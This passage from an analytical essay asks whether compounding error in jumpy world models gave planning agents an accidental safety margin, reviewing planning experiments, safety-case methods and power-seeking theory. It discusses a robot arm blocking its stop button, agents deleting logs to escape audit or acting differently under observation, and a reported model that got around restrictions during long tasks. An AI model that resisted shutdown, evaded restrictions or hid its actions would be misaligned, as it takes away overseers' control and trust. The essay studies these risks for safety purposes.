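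The Amsterdam researchers found that a flat planner did worse when it looked further ahead. For goals 75 steps away, LeWorldModel's planner succeeded 18.0% of the time with a lookahead of 25 environment steps, 10.7% with 50 and 3.3% with 75. Both compounding error and a less thorough search could explain the decline, because the planner tried the same number of candidate plans at every lookahead, as in *HaM-World*, and so covered a smaller share of the possible plans when they were longer.

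Farebrother and colleagues come closest to varying only the model's accuracy. For each set of policies, they trained two jumpy models, one with and one without their horizon-consistency objective, and used the same planner with both. The objective cut long-range error by up to 28% but improved planning success by only about 5% in relative terms. They explain that the planner worked with average distances of 50 to 100 steps, where the model trained without the objective was already accurate enough to rank the candidate plans correctly.

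This suggests that planning success stops rising with accuracy once the model is accurate enough to separate good plans from bad ones. Accuracy still matters below that point, since a planner with a bad enough model ranks plans at random. A planner that used distances of 200 steps or more might have gained more from the better model, but the tasks in this benchmark didn't require one.

### A smaller search

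An experiment in HWM's mazes separates the effect of jumping from the effect of searching. It compares two jumpy planners that jump equally far and chain equally many predictions. The standard planner describes each jump with a compressed code of eight numbers, while the other uses the full list of motor commands.

| Planner | Medium mazes | Hardest mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 84% | 44% |
| Jumps over full lists of commands | 52% | 37% |
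| Jumps over compressed macro-actions | 95% | 83% |

Planning with uncompressed jumps did worse than planning one step at a time. The paper attributes the difference to the size of the search, because a longer description gives the planner more numbers to choose. It doesn't report the uncompressed version's prediction error, so part of the difference could come from a less accurate model. Even so, the result suggests that chaining fewer predictions is not enough to improve planning.

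The computing figures support the same conclusion. In the medium mazes, the flat planner could come close to the hierarchical one with much more computing time per decision. Extra search can't make a model more accurate, and may even find more of its mistakes, so much of the gap in these mazes was probably due to search.

Hi-LeWM's smaller search didn't help because the planner could choose macro-actions unlike those used in training. Each macro-action is a list of 32 numbers. The upper model was trained only on lists that the network had produced from real sequences of commands, but during planning the standard search could propose any 32 numbers. The upper model still predicts an outcome for a list that matches no real behaviour, and nothing keeps that prediction realistic.

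*Mind the Gap* measured the effect on two-jump plans towards goals 50 steps away. It compared the predicted states with the states the recorded agent passed through, first predicting from the recorded macro-actions and then from the ones the search chose.

| Squared error | Recorded macro-actions | Macro-actions chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|
| After the first jump | 0.081 | 0.347 |
| After the second jump | 0.216 | 0.011 |

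The jumpy planner exploited its model. Its search found plans that the model predicted would end almost exactly at the goal, much closer than it predicted for the macro-actions that had really led there. The intermediate states in those plans were far from the recorded ones. The planner scores only the final state, but the lower planner has to act on the first intermediate state, so a plan with an excellent score could send the agent towards a useless subgoal.

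The 0.347 measures difference from the recording, so a plan that took a different but good route would also raise it. Other evidence makes this explanation unlikely. When the researchers turned the chosen subgoals back into images, the images were blurred and didn't resemble positions the agent could reach. When they replaced the subgoals with real intermediate states from the recordings, the lower planner succeeded 73.3% of the time, so it could follow good subgoals.

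The remedy was to start the search from macro-actions that the network had produced from training recordings, and to allow only small changes to them. For goals 50 steps away, this raised success from 38.7% to 48.7%. A second change was *staged execution*, in which the upper planner plans once, at the start, and the lower planner works through the subgoals in order. Staged execution alone gave 42.0% success. The two changes together gave 64.0%, compared with 52.7% for the flat planner.

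The researchers did not retrain the jumpy model between these tests, so its errors for any given macro-action stayed the same. Planning with it did 14 points worse or 11 points better than flat planning, depending on how the planner searched. The 11-point gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers report the best setting they found and tried more settings for the hierarchical planner than for the flat one.

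For goals 75 steps away, staged execution did less well, at 22.0%, because the agent committed to a long plan that it couldn't correct. The restricted search with regular replanning reached 32.7%, compared with 18.0% for the flat planner.

Unrestricted jumps did raise success on a task with a robot arm and a cube, from 53.3% to 66.7% for goals 75 steps away. The Amsterdam researchers warn against taking their results as evidence that hierarchy is generally weak, since HWM did much better on Push-T with a larger model.

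The successful planners in the other four studies all kept their search close to behaviour seen in training. HWM and *H-JEPA* limited each number in a macro-action to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the values from training. The 2023 planner drew its skills from the distribution they were trained to fit, and Farebrother and colleagues used their jumpy model to propose the subgoals.

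### Ready-made skills

A jumpy planner can also gain from the behaviour already built into its skills. The one-step planner in the 2023 study has to assemble a grasp from separate small movements, and most randomly sampled sequences will consist of movements that largely cancel out. The jumpy planner picks one skill that produces ten coordinated movements. Its skills were learned from recordings that included lifting the red object and holding it above the blue one, which is similar to holding it above the green one.

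The robot needed planning as well as the skills. It earned a return of 266 on that task when it planned, compared with 13 when it followed skills chosen at random.

The one-step planner had higher returns than the jumpy planner on three of the nine tasks. The difference was tiny for reaching the red object (376 against 374) but clear for reaching the green object (376 against 241) and lifting it (115 against 60). None of the recordings showed the gripper holding the green object, so the jumpy planner had no suitable skill to choose, and its model could hardly predict states in which the task had succeeded. This gap in the recordings affects a one-step model less, because the gripper moves in the same way whichever object it is heading for.

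Farebrother and colleagues repeated their experiment with five families of policies, and the results show how much the policies affected success. In the largest maze and the four-cube task, success varied greatly between families, even though the researchers trained the jumpy models the same way for all of them.

| Policy family | Largest maze, policy alone | With planning | Four cubes, policy alone | With planning |
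|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical imitation | 42% | 79% | 24% | 67% |
| Contrastive learning | 16% | 29% | 0% | 39% |
| Simple imitation | 0% | 3% | 0% | 76% |
| One-step reinforcement learning | 0% | 2% | 1% | 60% |
| TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 0% | 1% | 0% | 57% |

In the maze, planning roughly doubled the success rate of the two families that could already cross it sometimes, but barely helped the other three. With the cubes, the policies almost never succeeded on their own, but the planner using them usually did, probably because each policy could already move one cube and the planner only had to put the moves in order. With a single cube, simple imitation succeeded 90% of the time. A planner over policies can do much better than any one policy, but it still needs policies that can carry out the parts of the task.

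The threefold gain in the same paper can be roughly split into two parts. The researchers also tested a planner that used the jumpy models but chose a single policy and assumed that the agent would follow it for the rest of the episode. The full planner was 89% better than this one and 201% better than the one-step planner. Dividing the two averages, which is only approximate, gives a factor of about 1.6 for choosing a policy with the help of jumps and a further factor of 1.9 for putting policies in sequence.

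Neither factor isolates compounding error. The one-step planner drew its candidate actions from the policy for the final goal, so it could choose among slightly different attempts to go straight to that goal. The full planner could send the robot to an intermediate place first. If the policy for the final goal never tries a useful detour, even a one-step planner with a perfect model will rarely find it.

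### A better measure of progress

In the most striking of the five results, a real robot's success rate at picking up a cup rose from 0% to 70%, over 50 trials. This result also has the clearest explanation, which does not involve compounding error.

The flat planner gets stuck on the greedy shortcuts described earlier, because reaching for the cup and gripping it can make the scene look less like the goal image. It solved only two of the seven drawer tasks, both of which could be done with a straight push or pull.

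*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* tested whether the model caused the flat planner's failures. For each task, the researchers prepared one extra picture of the arm at the point of gripping the object. The flat planner aimed for this picture first, then for the final goal.

| Planner | Subgoal | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 0% | 0% |
| Flat | Picture supplied by the researchers | 80% | 80% |
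| HWM | Its own prediction | 70% | 60% |
| HWM | Picture supplied by the researchers | 80% | 80% |

With the same short-step model and the same errors, the flat planner went from 0% to 80%, slightly better than HWM with its own subgoals. The model was already accurate enough, but the flat planner had lacked a target that it could approach directly, which HWM's upper level supplied. The flat planner also planned only 6 predictions ahead, and in the error test the lower model was more accurate than the upper one over that range.

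Success in AntMaze depends only on where the robot stands, but the flat planner in *H-JEPA* measures progress by comparing complete latent states, which also record the position of the robot's legs. A robot one step from the goal with its legs in the wrong position can therefore be as far from the goal in latent space as a robot in another corridor. The researchers mapped these distances and found that the lowest latent space gave nearly the same distance for every place that wasn't close to the goal, so the planner had almost no information about which way to move.

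The higher levels lose this fast-changing detail. The researchers trained small networks to recover information about the robot from the latent states at each level. The robot's location remained easy to recover at the top level, while its pose became harder to recover with each level. In a second environment, which had a moving dot that jumped at random times, the higher levels kept the agent's position but lost the dot's. The training did not specify what to drop. Each level learns to keep what it can predict over its own time scale, and a leg's position is hard to predict many steps ahead.

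This abstraction appeared only where the world has clearly separate fast and slow parts. On Push-T and the cube task, everything changes at similar speeds, and the higher levels kept nearly all the detail. Abstraction can also discard information the planner needs. In videos of real robots in many different rooms, the room is much easier to predict than the arm, so the model learned to represent the room and ignored the robot. Its plans were no better than leaving the arm still. The researchers had to add a training term that made the model infer the action from each pair of consecutive states.

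One experiment tested how much the measure of progress contributes by itself. It kept the short-step model and the flat search and changed only the latent space in which the planner measured its distance from the goal. The table gives AntMaze success rates for models of different depths. The separately trained flat baseline reached 18%.

| Levels in the model | Flat planning, best higher-level measure | Full hierarchical planning |
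|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 39% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 63% |

The better measure accounts for 13 of the 21 points gained over the baseline with two levels and 4 of the 55 gained with three, though those 4 points could be due to chance.

*H-JEPA* also reports a test of the opposite change, a three-level planner in which all levels shared one latent space, as in HWM. This planner had the jumps but not the more abstract measure. The full system did nearly twice as well, which puts the shared-space version a little under 40%. Compared with the flat baseline, the more abstract measure alone added about 4 points, jumps alone added about 20, and the two together added 55. More than half of the gain appeared only when the two were combined, probably because a planner that takes long jumps needs a measure that still works at a long distance.

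Compounding error could explain only the 20 points for jumps alone, and *H-JEPA* gives other reasons even for those. Its introduction names compounding as a weakness of flat planners, but its analysis of the causes never measures prediction error. The analysis points to shorter rollouts, which save computation, and to a smaller search. It also shows that subgoals are easier to approach than distant goals. The researchers used recordings of an expert to check how steadily the measured distance to a goal fell as the expert got closer. On a scale where 1 means a steady fall, the scores across the four environments were between 0.48 and 0.75 for the final goal and between 0.89 and 1.00 for the next subgoal. The test involved no prediction, yet the measured distance to the final goal often stalled or rose while the expert was on the right route.

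### How much of the gain comes from less compounding

On the real robot, less compounding of prediction error explains little or none of the gain, because the flat planner succeeded once it had a usable subgoal. In AntMaze, it explains at most the 20 points gained from jumps alone, plus an unknown part of the gain that appeared only in combination. In HWM's mazes, jumps without a compressed search gave no gain. In the two studies with ready-made skills or policies, the jumpy planner had better building blocks than the baseline, so the published numbers aren't enough to work out how much of the gain came from less compounding.

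The strongest evidence that compounding error limits planning comes from HWM's results on Push-T with goals 75 steps away. The flat planner, which chained 15 predictions from a model with no rollout training, succeeded 17% of the time, while the hierarchical planner, which used temporal jumps, succeeded 61% of the time. But the hierarchical planner also had a smaller search and nearer targets, which could also explain the gain, and nobody has measured the two models' prediction errors over that distance on Push-T.

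Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator, as suggested earlier for *HaM-World*, could also show why jumps help on Push-T. If the flat planner's success then rose from about 17% to about 60%, prediction error would have been the main obstacle. If it stayed near 17%, jumps would have been helping for other reasons. None of the five studies ran this test. In the valley example from Liu and colleagues, a planner with perfect predictions never sets off, which suggests that on tasks with detours the flat planner would often stay stuck even with the simulator.

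Premise 3 therefore holds only in a weaker form than the argument states. Jumps reduce error over longer distances, and planners that use them succeed at tasks that flat planners mostly fail. But much of the improvement comes from subgoals, compressed choices and practised skills, all of which a planner can use with its existing one-step model. For example, the flat planner on the real robot needed only one extra picture as a subgoal.

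## Whether the short lookahead was a safety margin

A longer useful lookahead reduces safety only if the shorter one was protecting people, as premise 4 assumes. The experiments on mazes and robot arms can't confirm this, because they measured success at harmless tasks and gave the agents no harmful option with a delayed benefit. The case for premise 4 therefore rests mostly on theory about what long-range planners have reason to do.

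### What a safety margin would consist of

To claim a safety margin, a developer has to name a harm, find the level of ability at which the system could cause it, and measure how far below that level the system is. For example, the robot arm might slide a box in front of its stop button. If blocking the button brings a benefit only after 200 environment steps and the planner's useful lookahead is 10 steps, the margin is 190 steps of lookahead.

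That figure is wrong if something else can lead the arm to block the button, such as a value function that favours blocked buttons or a subgoal picture of the box in front of the button. On the real robot, the flat planner picked up the cup in most trials once it was given one extra picture, so it would have been a serious mistake to treat its earlier failures as evidence of a wide safety margin.

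A record without harm is weaker evidence still. The system may be far below the threshold or just below it, or it may be well above and have had no occasion to act. People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting, have to rule out the last two possibilities. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what it takes to argue from *inability*, meaning that the system is too weak to cause the harm even with every restriction removed:

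1. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists the ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm.
2. The team designs harmless proxy tasks that the system would have to manage in order to do any of these things.
3. Developers train the system on the proxy tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, and it still fails.
4. They show that this training brings out whatever ability the system has.
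5. They show that the inability will last for as long as the system is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. They show that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system itself.

Compounding error does badly on this list. Step 3 is hard to pass for any agent with a trainable value function or policy. Given enough demonstrations of a blocked button, such an arm could learn to block it with a lookahead of 3 steps, or none. A planner that only compares its last simulated state with a goal picture might pass, because the demonstrations could only improve its model. Compounding error does even worse on step 5, because researchers are working to reduce it and a designer can install a better model at any time.

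But a short lookahead could help with step 6. Clymer and colleagues worry that a system might devise harmful strategies the red team missed, and suggest that developers could argue against this by evaluating the system's planning ability. A planner that can't work out long, unfamiliar plans is less likely to surprise its red team.

Clymer and colleagues also use the phrase "margin of safety", meaning the distance between what a system can do and the dangerous ability. They recommend measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. For the robot arm, engineers could set the delay between blocking the button and the resulting benefit to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps, and record the longest delay at which the arm still blocks it. They would repeat the test with a longer lookahead, more search and helpful subgoals, since a later user might add any of these. None of the experiments on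 jumpy planners included such a test, so no measured margin supports premise 4.

Safety-case researchers expect even well-supported arguments that a system can't cause harm to hold only temporarily. Clymer and colleagues rate tests for dangerous abilities as potentially strong evidence, but of little use for very capable systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says early safety cases will probably rely on inability, but that systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds if AI capabilities keep advancing. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes the same prediction about arguments that a system cannot manipulate people. Developers would then have to show that a system able to cause the harm would reliably not do so. If compounding error did provide some protection, its loss would fit this pattern, except that nobody would be watching for it because the protection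 was never documented.

### Why distant payoffs matter

Many of the actions that worry safety researchers set an agent back at first and benefit it later. For example, an agent gains nothing immediately by gathering resources it doesn't yet need or by hiding a fault from its operators.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the strongest published claim about long-range planning. They argue that if an agent plans over a long time horizon far more effectively than people do, and aims to maximise a reward that people can withhold, it has a strong incentive to remove those people from control when it gets the chance. They extend the argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general, and propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable ones.

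Their proposal is so strict because they expect tests to miss the problem. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Cohen was a research fellow, asks in its summary, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), how anyone can find out whether a system would evade human control without giving it an opportunity to do so.

Probably the best reason to think that short-sighted planning gives some safety is that it could make tests more informative. Suppose an agent would gain by misbehaving during a test, but would gain more by behaving well and misbehaving after its release. If it only counts what happens before the test ends, it has no reason to wait. Its behaviour in the test would then be a better guide to its behaviour afterwards, at least if training hasn't already taught it to act differently under observation.

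However, Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents far more capable than any of the planners described so far. Their argument is a reason to fear a planner that outperforms people over long periods. For a robot, 30 steps may amount to a few seconds of movement, and nothing in the argument suggests that raising its lookahead from 10 steps to 30 brings it noticeably closer to that point.

### Power and the discount factor

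*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) connects the incentive to gain power with the discount factor in exact terms. Its measure of a state's power is the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of what an optimal agent could earn from that state onwards:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected discounted reward available from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in $s$, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. A state has high power if the agent can do well from it under many different goals.

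A small example shows the effect of the discount factor. A robot can switch itself off, or it can walk down a corridor for $d$ steps and then stay in whichever of three rooms it prefers. The off state, each step of the corridor and each room has its own reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The robot knows all these rewards and collects the one for its current state at each time step.

Switching off earns the off state's reward $r_{\text{off}}$ per step forever. Walking earns a weighted average: the corridor has a total weight of $1-\gamma^d$ and an average reward of 1/2, and the best room has a weight of $\gamma^d$ and an average reward of 3/4, the expected maximum of three random draws. Because $r_{\text{off}}$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. The chance that an optimal robot walks is therefore

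$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma^d)+\tfrac34\gamma^d=\tfrac12+\tfrac14\gamma^d.$$

With a corridor of 50 steps, the robot avoids the off state in 50.1% of cases if $\gamma=0.9$, in 65.1% if $\gamma=0.99$ and in 73.8% if $\gamma=0.999$. The preference for staying on comes entirely from the choice of rooms, and it weakens when the robot discounts those rooms heavily.

A short lookahead has much the same effect as a low discount factor. Suppose the robot weights all rewards equally but simulates only $H$ steps and has no value function. If $H$ is 50 or less, its simulations never reach a room, and it walks in half of cases. With $H=60$ it walks in 54% of cases, and with $H=200$ in 69%. So premise 4 is true of some agents, and a model that supports longer rollouts would strengthen their incentive to avoid being switched off.

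The published theorems are much more general than this example, but they also have conditions. They apply to environments with finitely many states and to agents that know the environment and act optimally. The environment must also have a certain symmetry, which roughly means that the options that follow one choice must include a copy of the options that follow the other. The conclusion holds for most reward functions in a mathematical sense, but training may not produce a typical one. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a counterexample in which the choice that leads to more power is not more likely to be optimal.

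Real agents are never exactly optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to slightly suboptimal agents. A planner whose rollouts go wrong after 20 steps may be far from optimal on an objective that depends on outcomes 200 steps ahead, in which case the theorems don't cover it. This gives premise 4 a little support, but it isn't evidence that such an agent avoids seeking power, since the theorems only give conditions under which one should expect power-seeking.

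### How much long plans gain in an unpredictable world

Long plans might gain an agent little even with a perfect model, because beyond some distance an elaborate forecast does no better than a rule of thumb. A detailed simulation predicts tomorrow's weather better than a seasonal average does, but the two do about equally well for a day six months away. If businesses and governments are similarly unpredictable, an AI system would have its greatest advantage in tasks such as engineering, where people can judge each piece of work soon after it is finished. People with short-range AI tools could then compete with a long-range planner. On this view, compounding error never prevented much danger, because the world's unpredictability would have limited planning to a similar degree anyway.

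The earlier calculation for fast-growing errors supports part of this, because even a perfect model's predictions eventually go wrong if it starts from a slightly inaccurate measurement.

But a plan can succeed without detailed predictions. A box in front of a button will probably still be there in an hour, even though nobody can predict where each person in the building will be. Some quantities also change slowly or grow steadily for years, such as a company's savings or the number of computers it owns. A planner can reason about these first and fill in the details closer to the time, which is roughly how a planner with several levels of jumps works.

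Uncertainty can even make power more attractive. Suppose the robot in the corridor learns which room is best only when it gets there. It can't plan for a particular room in advance, but the walk is still worth as much on average because the robot can choose later. Money and freedom from interruption are useful in many possible futures, so an agent can have reason to acquire them without predicting which one will occur.

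Competing firms might adopt a long-range planner even if it earned them only slightly more than a short-range one. Better prediction probably gives the largest advantage at medium time ranges, because two forecasters of different skill do about equally well for the next minute, when both are accurate, and for the next century, when neither is. Whether any seriously harmful plan falls within that medium range is an empirical question that nobody has settled for the planners in this literature.

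Many harms don't need a long plan. If the arm earns its reward when a camera detects a cup at the destination, it could push a picture of a cup in front of the camera within a few steps, so a lookahead of 10 would not prevent this. If the engineers discover the trick a week later and train the arm against it, the result might be an arm that moves real cups, or one whose tricks take longer than a week to discover. In the second case, the agent's behaviour would depend on events well beyond its lookahead, even though its model had not improved. This second outcome is a conjecture, but it points to a gap in premise 4, because an agent with a short lookahead can end up serving a long-range goal through the way people select and correct it.

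### Wrong plans and delayed harm

Compounding error spoils all long plans, including those that would have kept people safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes how a prediction error could cause an accident. A robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. Its internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses that path. By the time the robot sees the obstacle, a delay in carrying out commands may have left it too little time to stop. The example is hypothetical, but each step is a familiar weakness of planning systems, and planners tend to favour over-optimistic predictions, which makes the robot more likely to choose the unsafe path.

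A more accurate model isn't automatically safer either. Wang and colleagues distinguish between information that is sufficient for a task and information that is sufficient for safety. A model that only predicts reward can represent two situations identically even when they differ in something the agent needs to know to avoid an accident. The same problem applies to the more abstract jumpy models. The upper levels of H-JEPA did not retain the position of a dot that moved at random, which did no harm in a navigation test. If the unpredictable object were somebody's hand, a planner working at that level might choose a path through it. A jumpy model could therefore reduce safety for a reason unrelated to longer lookahead.

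There is some evidence about long tasks from outside robotics. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced AI models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They split each model's errors into *bias*, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and *variance*, the part that changes from run to run. Their measure of incoherence is the share due to variance:

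$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{total error}}.$$

In every task and frontier model measured, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments.

The result suggests that scattered accidents matter more in long tasks, relative to steady pursuit of a bad goal, which weakens the case for fearing long plans. However, incoherence is the variable part's share of the error, so it can rise while consistent error also grows. If consistent error rose from 1 to 2 and variable error from 1 to 6, incoherence would rise from 50% to 75% even though consistent error had doubled. Hägele and colleagues also don't attribute the pattern to compounding error in a world model, so it is only an analogy for the planners discussed here.

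Foresight can also protect people from harms that arrive late. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate a computer the way a person would. The paper describes an agent setting up a programming project that tried to get the code running by changing the computer's own version of Python. The change solves the immediate problem but breaks other software that relies on the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system. A guardrail that checks only whether an action looks dangerous now would allow the change.

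For each proposed action, SafePred uses a language model to predict the next screen and the action's effect on the rest of the task, such as whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. It compares both predictions with written safety policies and gives the action a risk score. If every proposed action scores above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation of the risk and has to reconsider.

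Chen and colleagues deliberately avoid long rollouts, which they call unreliable in changing or hostile environments. Their second prediction skips to the distant consequence, so it resembles a jump. They report safety scores above 97.6% on two sets of tests and, on one of them, WASP, up to 21.4% better task performance than guardrails without lookahead. WASP consists of attacks through instructions hidden in web pages, all of which Chen and colleagues classify as short-term risks, so the improvement there is little evidence of how well the guardrail handles delayed risks.

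The objection to premise 4 is still a good one, because reliable long-range prediction could make guardrails like this more useful, and a limit on prediction would also limit their usefulness. But the same prediction can serve opposite purposes. One delayed harm that Chen and colleagues mention is an agent deleting a computer's logs, so that nobody can trace what happened. A guardrail would use a prediction of that outcome to stop the agent, but a planner that scored better when nobody could audit it would use the same prediction as a reason to delete the logs. Which happens depends on how the system scores the predicted outcome, and changing only the model doesn't change the scoring.

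### Replacing only the model

People often state the argument's conclusion more strongly, claiming that progress on jumpy models *directly* erodes a safety margin. One way to test this is to replace an agent's one-step model with a jumpy one, keep its objective, value function and computing budget fixed, and check whether a dangerous option becomes attractive.

Return to the arm and its stop button. Delivering the cup earns 10 units of reward after 200 steps. Sliding the box in front of the button costs 1 unit at the start. Without the box, there is a probability $p$ that a person stops the arm before it delivers the cup. With the box, the delivery always succeeds. Blocking the button therefore changes the agent's expected score by

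$$-1+10\,p\,\gamma^{200}.$$

A planner that applies a one-step model 10 times never reaches the delivery. It sees only the cost of 1 and leaves the button alone. If it applies a model with 20-step jumps 10 times, it reaches the delivery, and its choice then depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Weight of a reward after 200 steps | Blocking is worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | less than a billionth | never |
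| 0.99 | 0.13 | $p$ is above 75% |
| 0.997 | 0.55 | $p$ is above 18% |

With $\gamma=0.9$, the new model makes no difference, because the objective already gives the delivery too little weight to matter. With $\gamma=0.997$, an agent that used to leave the button alone might now block it, even though its objective hasn't changed.

For that to happen, the new model also has to predict the person's reaction. If no one presses the button in the training recordings, the model has no basis for estimating $p$, however far it jumps. The planner must also be able to propose the plan. The jumpy planners that did well in experiments stayed close to behaviour seen in training, so they would be unlikely to invent a new kind of movement. But pushing a box is an ordinary skill for a robot arm, and the harm comes from where the box ends up, so a planner that combines familiar skills could find this plan.

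The effect varies between the three kinds of agent described earlier. A planner without a value function can find the dangerous option as soon as its model changes, if the conditions above hold. For a planner with a value function, the new model matters mainly when the plan is unfamiliar. An agent that acts from a trained policy will behave as before until someone retrains it.

Retraining can also make the change hard to reverse. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), which supports the ban proposed by Cohen and colleagues, describes agents in which a slow planning system works out how to do a task and a fast system then learns to do similar tasks without further planning. If a jumpy planner found the blocked button once and the arm's fast system learned from it, restoring the old model wouldn't undo that learning.

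Temporal jumps therefore reduce safety directly only in a fairly narrow group of agents. These agents plan when they act, have an objective that already gives weight to distant outcomes, and failed to find a particular harmful plan because of their one-step models. Even for these agents, a sufficiently accurate one-step model with a larger search could have the same effect. For other agents, any loss of safety depends on a later human decision. For example, designers who see that a better model supports longer plans may raise the discount factor, which the analysis by Jiang and colleagues gives them good reason to do.

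### A model that worked for longer

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the closest thing to an observed case. The company had given a limited group of its staff access to a general-purpose model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes got around it. OpenAI's usual pre-release evaluations had not revealed this behaviour.

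OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added a monitor that follows the model's work as a whole, since steps that each look harmless can together lead to an unacceptable result. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

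The early models' tendency to give up looks much like an accidental limit. OpenAI doesn't describe it as a deliberate protection, and losing it exposed weaknesses in the surrounding safeguards. An unmeasured limit on AI behaviour could therefore plausibly provide some safety and then vanish as systems improve.

These failures are only loosely connected to jumpy models, however. OpenAI attributes them to persistence over a long working time and does not report a switch from a one-step model to a jumpy one. An agent that keeps replanning can persist with a very short lookahead, so the case is evidence about the reach of an agent's behaviour rather than its lookahead.

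OpenAI, however, found a weakness that made its models less safe. The models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and a forgotten instruction may be the one that forbids an action. This weakness grew with the length of the task, as compounding error does. When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions for longer, the model also obeyed them for longer.

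## Setting a horizon limit on purpose

Engineers who want an agent to plan only a short way ahead can't rely on compounding error to limit it. They have to choose a limit, build it in and check that it works. They can start from the length of the shortest plan that could cause the harm they want to prevent. If the robot arm gains from blocking its stop button only after 200 environment steps, the limit has to be below 200. It also has to be above 60, or the arm may not be able to plan the whole fetch. On many tasks, either no limit will allow the useful plans while ruling out the harmful ones, or nobody will know where to set it.

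### Counting in environment steps

A rule such as "no more than three planner steps" permits very different lookaheads, depending on the model.

| Model | One application covers | Three applications cover |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model | 1 environment step | 3 |
| Jumps of 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Geometric horizon model, discount 0.98 | 50 on average | 150 on average |
| Geometric horizon model, discount 0.99 | 100 on average | 300 on average |
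| H-JEPA in AntMaze, level 4 | 40 | 120 |

The last row involves two conversions. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang and colleagues count each level's planning horizon in that level's own steps. They double the stride at each level, so one step at level 4 spans eight steps at level 1. Each level-1 step is a block of actions, which lasts five environment steps in AntMaze.

A limit on the number of applications can even allow a longer plan while forbidding a shorter one. In the mazes, Farebrother and colleagues usually chain five segments that average 50, 50, 100, 100 and 200 environment steps, for a total of 500. For the four-cube task, one of their planners chains seven segments of 25 steps, for a total of 175. A limit of five applications would allow the 500-step plan and forbid the 175-step one.

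With a geometric horizon model, the average horizon isn't a firm limit either. If a planner chains three segments at a discount of 0.98, about 6% of its simulated futures run past 300 steps, twice the average. The designer can't discard those futures because the samples have no time stamps. A strict cut-off is easier to impose on a model with jumps of fixed length.

So a limit has to be in environment steps, preferably with the length of a step in seconds. If engineers double the rate at which the arm receives commands, 100 steps cover half as much time.

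### Planner, model or objective

The planner of Farebrother and colleagues has a horizon setting in each of the places where a designer might put a limit, and another in the ready-made policies that it combines. These are typical values for the largest maze:

| Part of the system | Setting | Average horizon in environment steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Five segments | 500 in total |
| Model | Highest discount factor in training, 0.996 | 250 per application |
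| Objective | Discount factor for scoring plans, 0.999 | 1,000 |
| Ready-made policies | Discount factors of 0.995 and 0.997, tried for three of the five families | 200 and 333 |

A limit in the planner is the easiest to set. The designer fixes the number of jumps and their length, and anyone who can read those settings can multiply them to check the limit. But it restricts only lookahead. If the designer cut this planner to a single 50-step segment, the robot would still carry out policies trained to optimize outcomes hundreds of steps away. A value function at the end of the rollout would also let outcomes beyond the limit affect the plan.

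A limit in the model restricts how far one application of it can reach, but this does little by itself because a planner can chain applications. Five applications at a discount of 0.996 reach 1,250 steps on average. The limit is also easy to exceed by accident, because the discount factor is an input to the network and a user can enter a higher value than the network saw in training. Farebrother and colleagues show predictions at 0.998, although their training settings give 0.996 as the maximum (they may have trained a separate model for this). Still, a limit in training makes long single jumps less reliable for anyone who later builds a different planner around the same model.

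A limit in the objective changes what the agent has reason to plan for. Designers can lower the discount factor, but this leaves some weight on every future reward. At 0.98, a reward 200 steps away keeps 1.8% of its value, so a payoff of 100 units is still worth more than 1 unit now. A finite horizon gives it no weight at all. The value functions of Pong and colleagues have one, because their step input $\tau$ counts down by one at every environment step:

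$$Q(s,a,g,\tau)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}\,[-D(s',g)] & \text{if }\tau=0,\\[2pt] \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g,\tau-1)] & \text{if }\tau>0.\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $g$ is the goal and $D$ is the distance between them. The agent receives its only reward when the count $\tau$ reaches zero, and nothing later affects the estimate. The limit is also in the right unit, because $\tau$ counts environment steps whatever the planner does. But Pong and colleagues also show how to plan over every $K$th state by linking several of these estimates, which lets a planner plan well past the horizon of any one of them.

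It also matters whether the count restarts. If the agent starts again from $\tau=25$ at every decision, it always cares about the next 25 steps. If the count instead runs down to a fixed deadline, the agent doesn't care about anything after the deadline. A fixed deadline would be better for designers who worry that an agent might behave well in a test and misbehave later.

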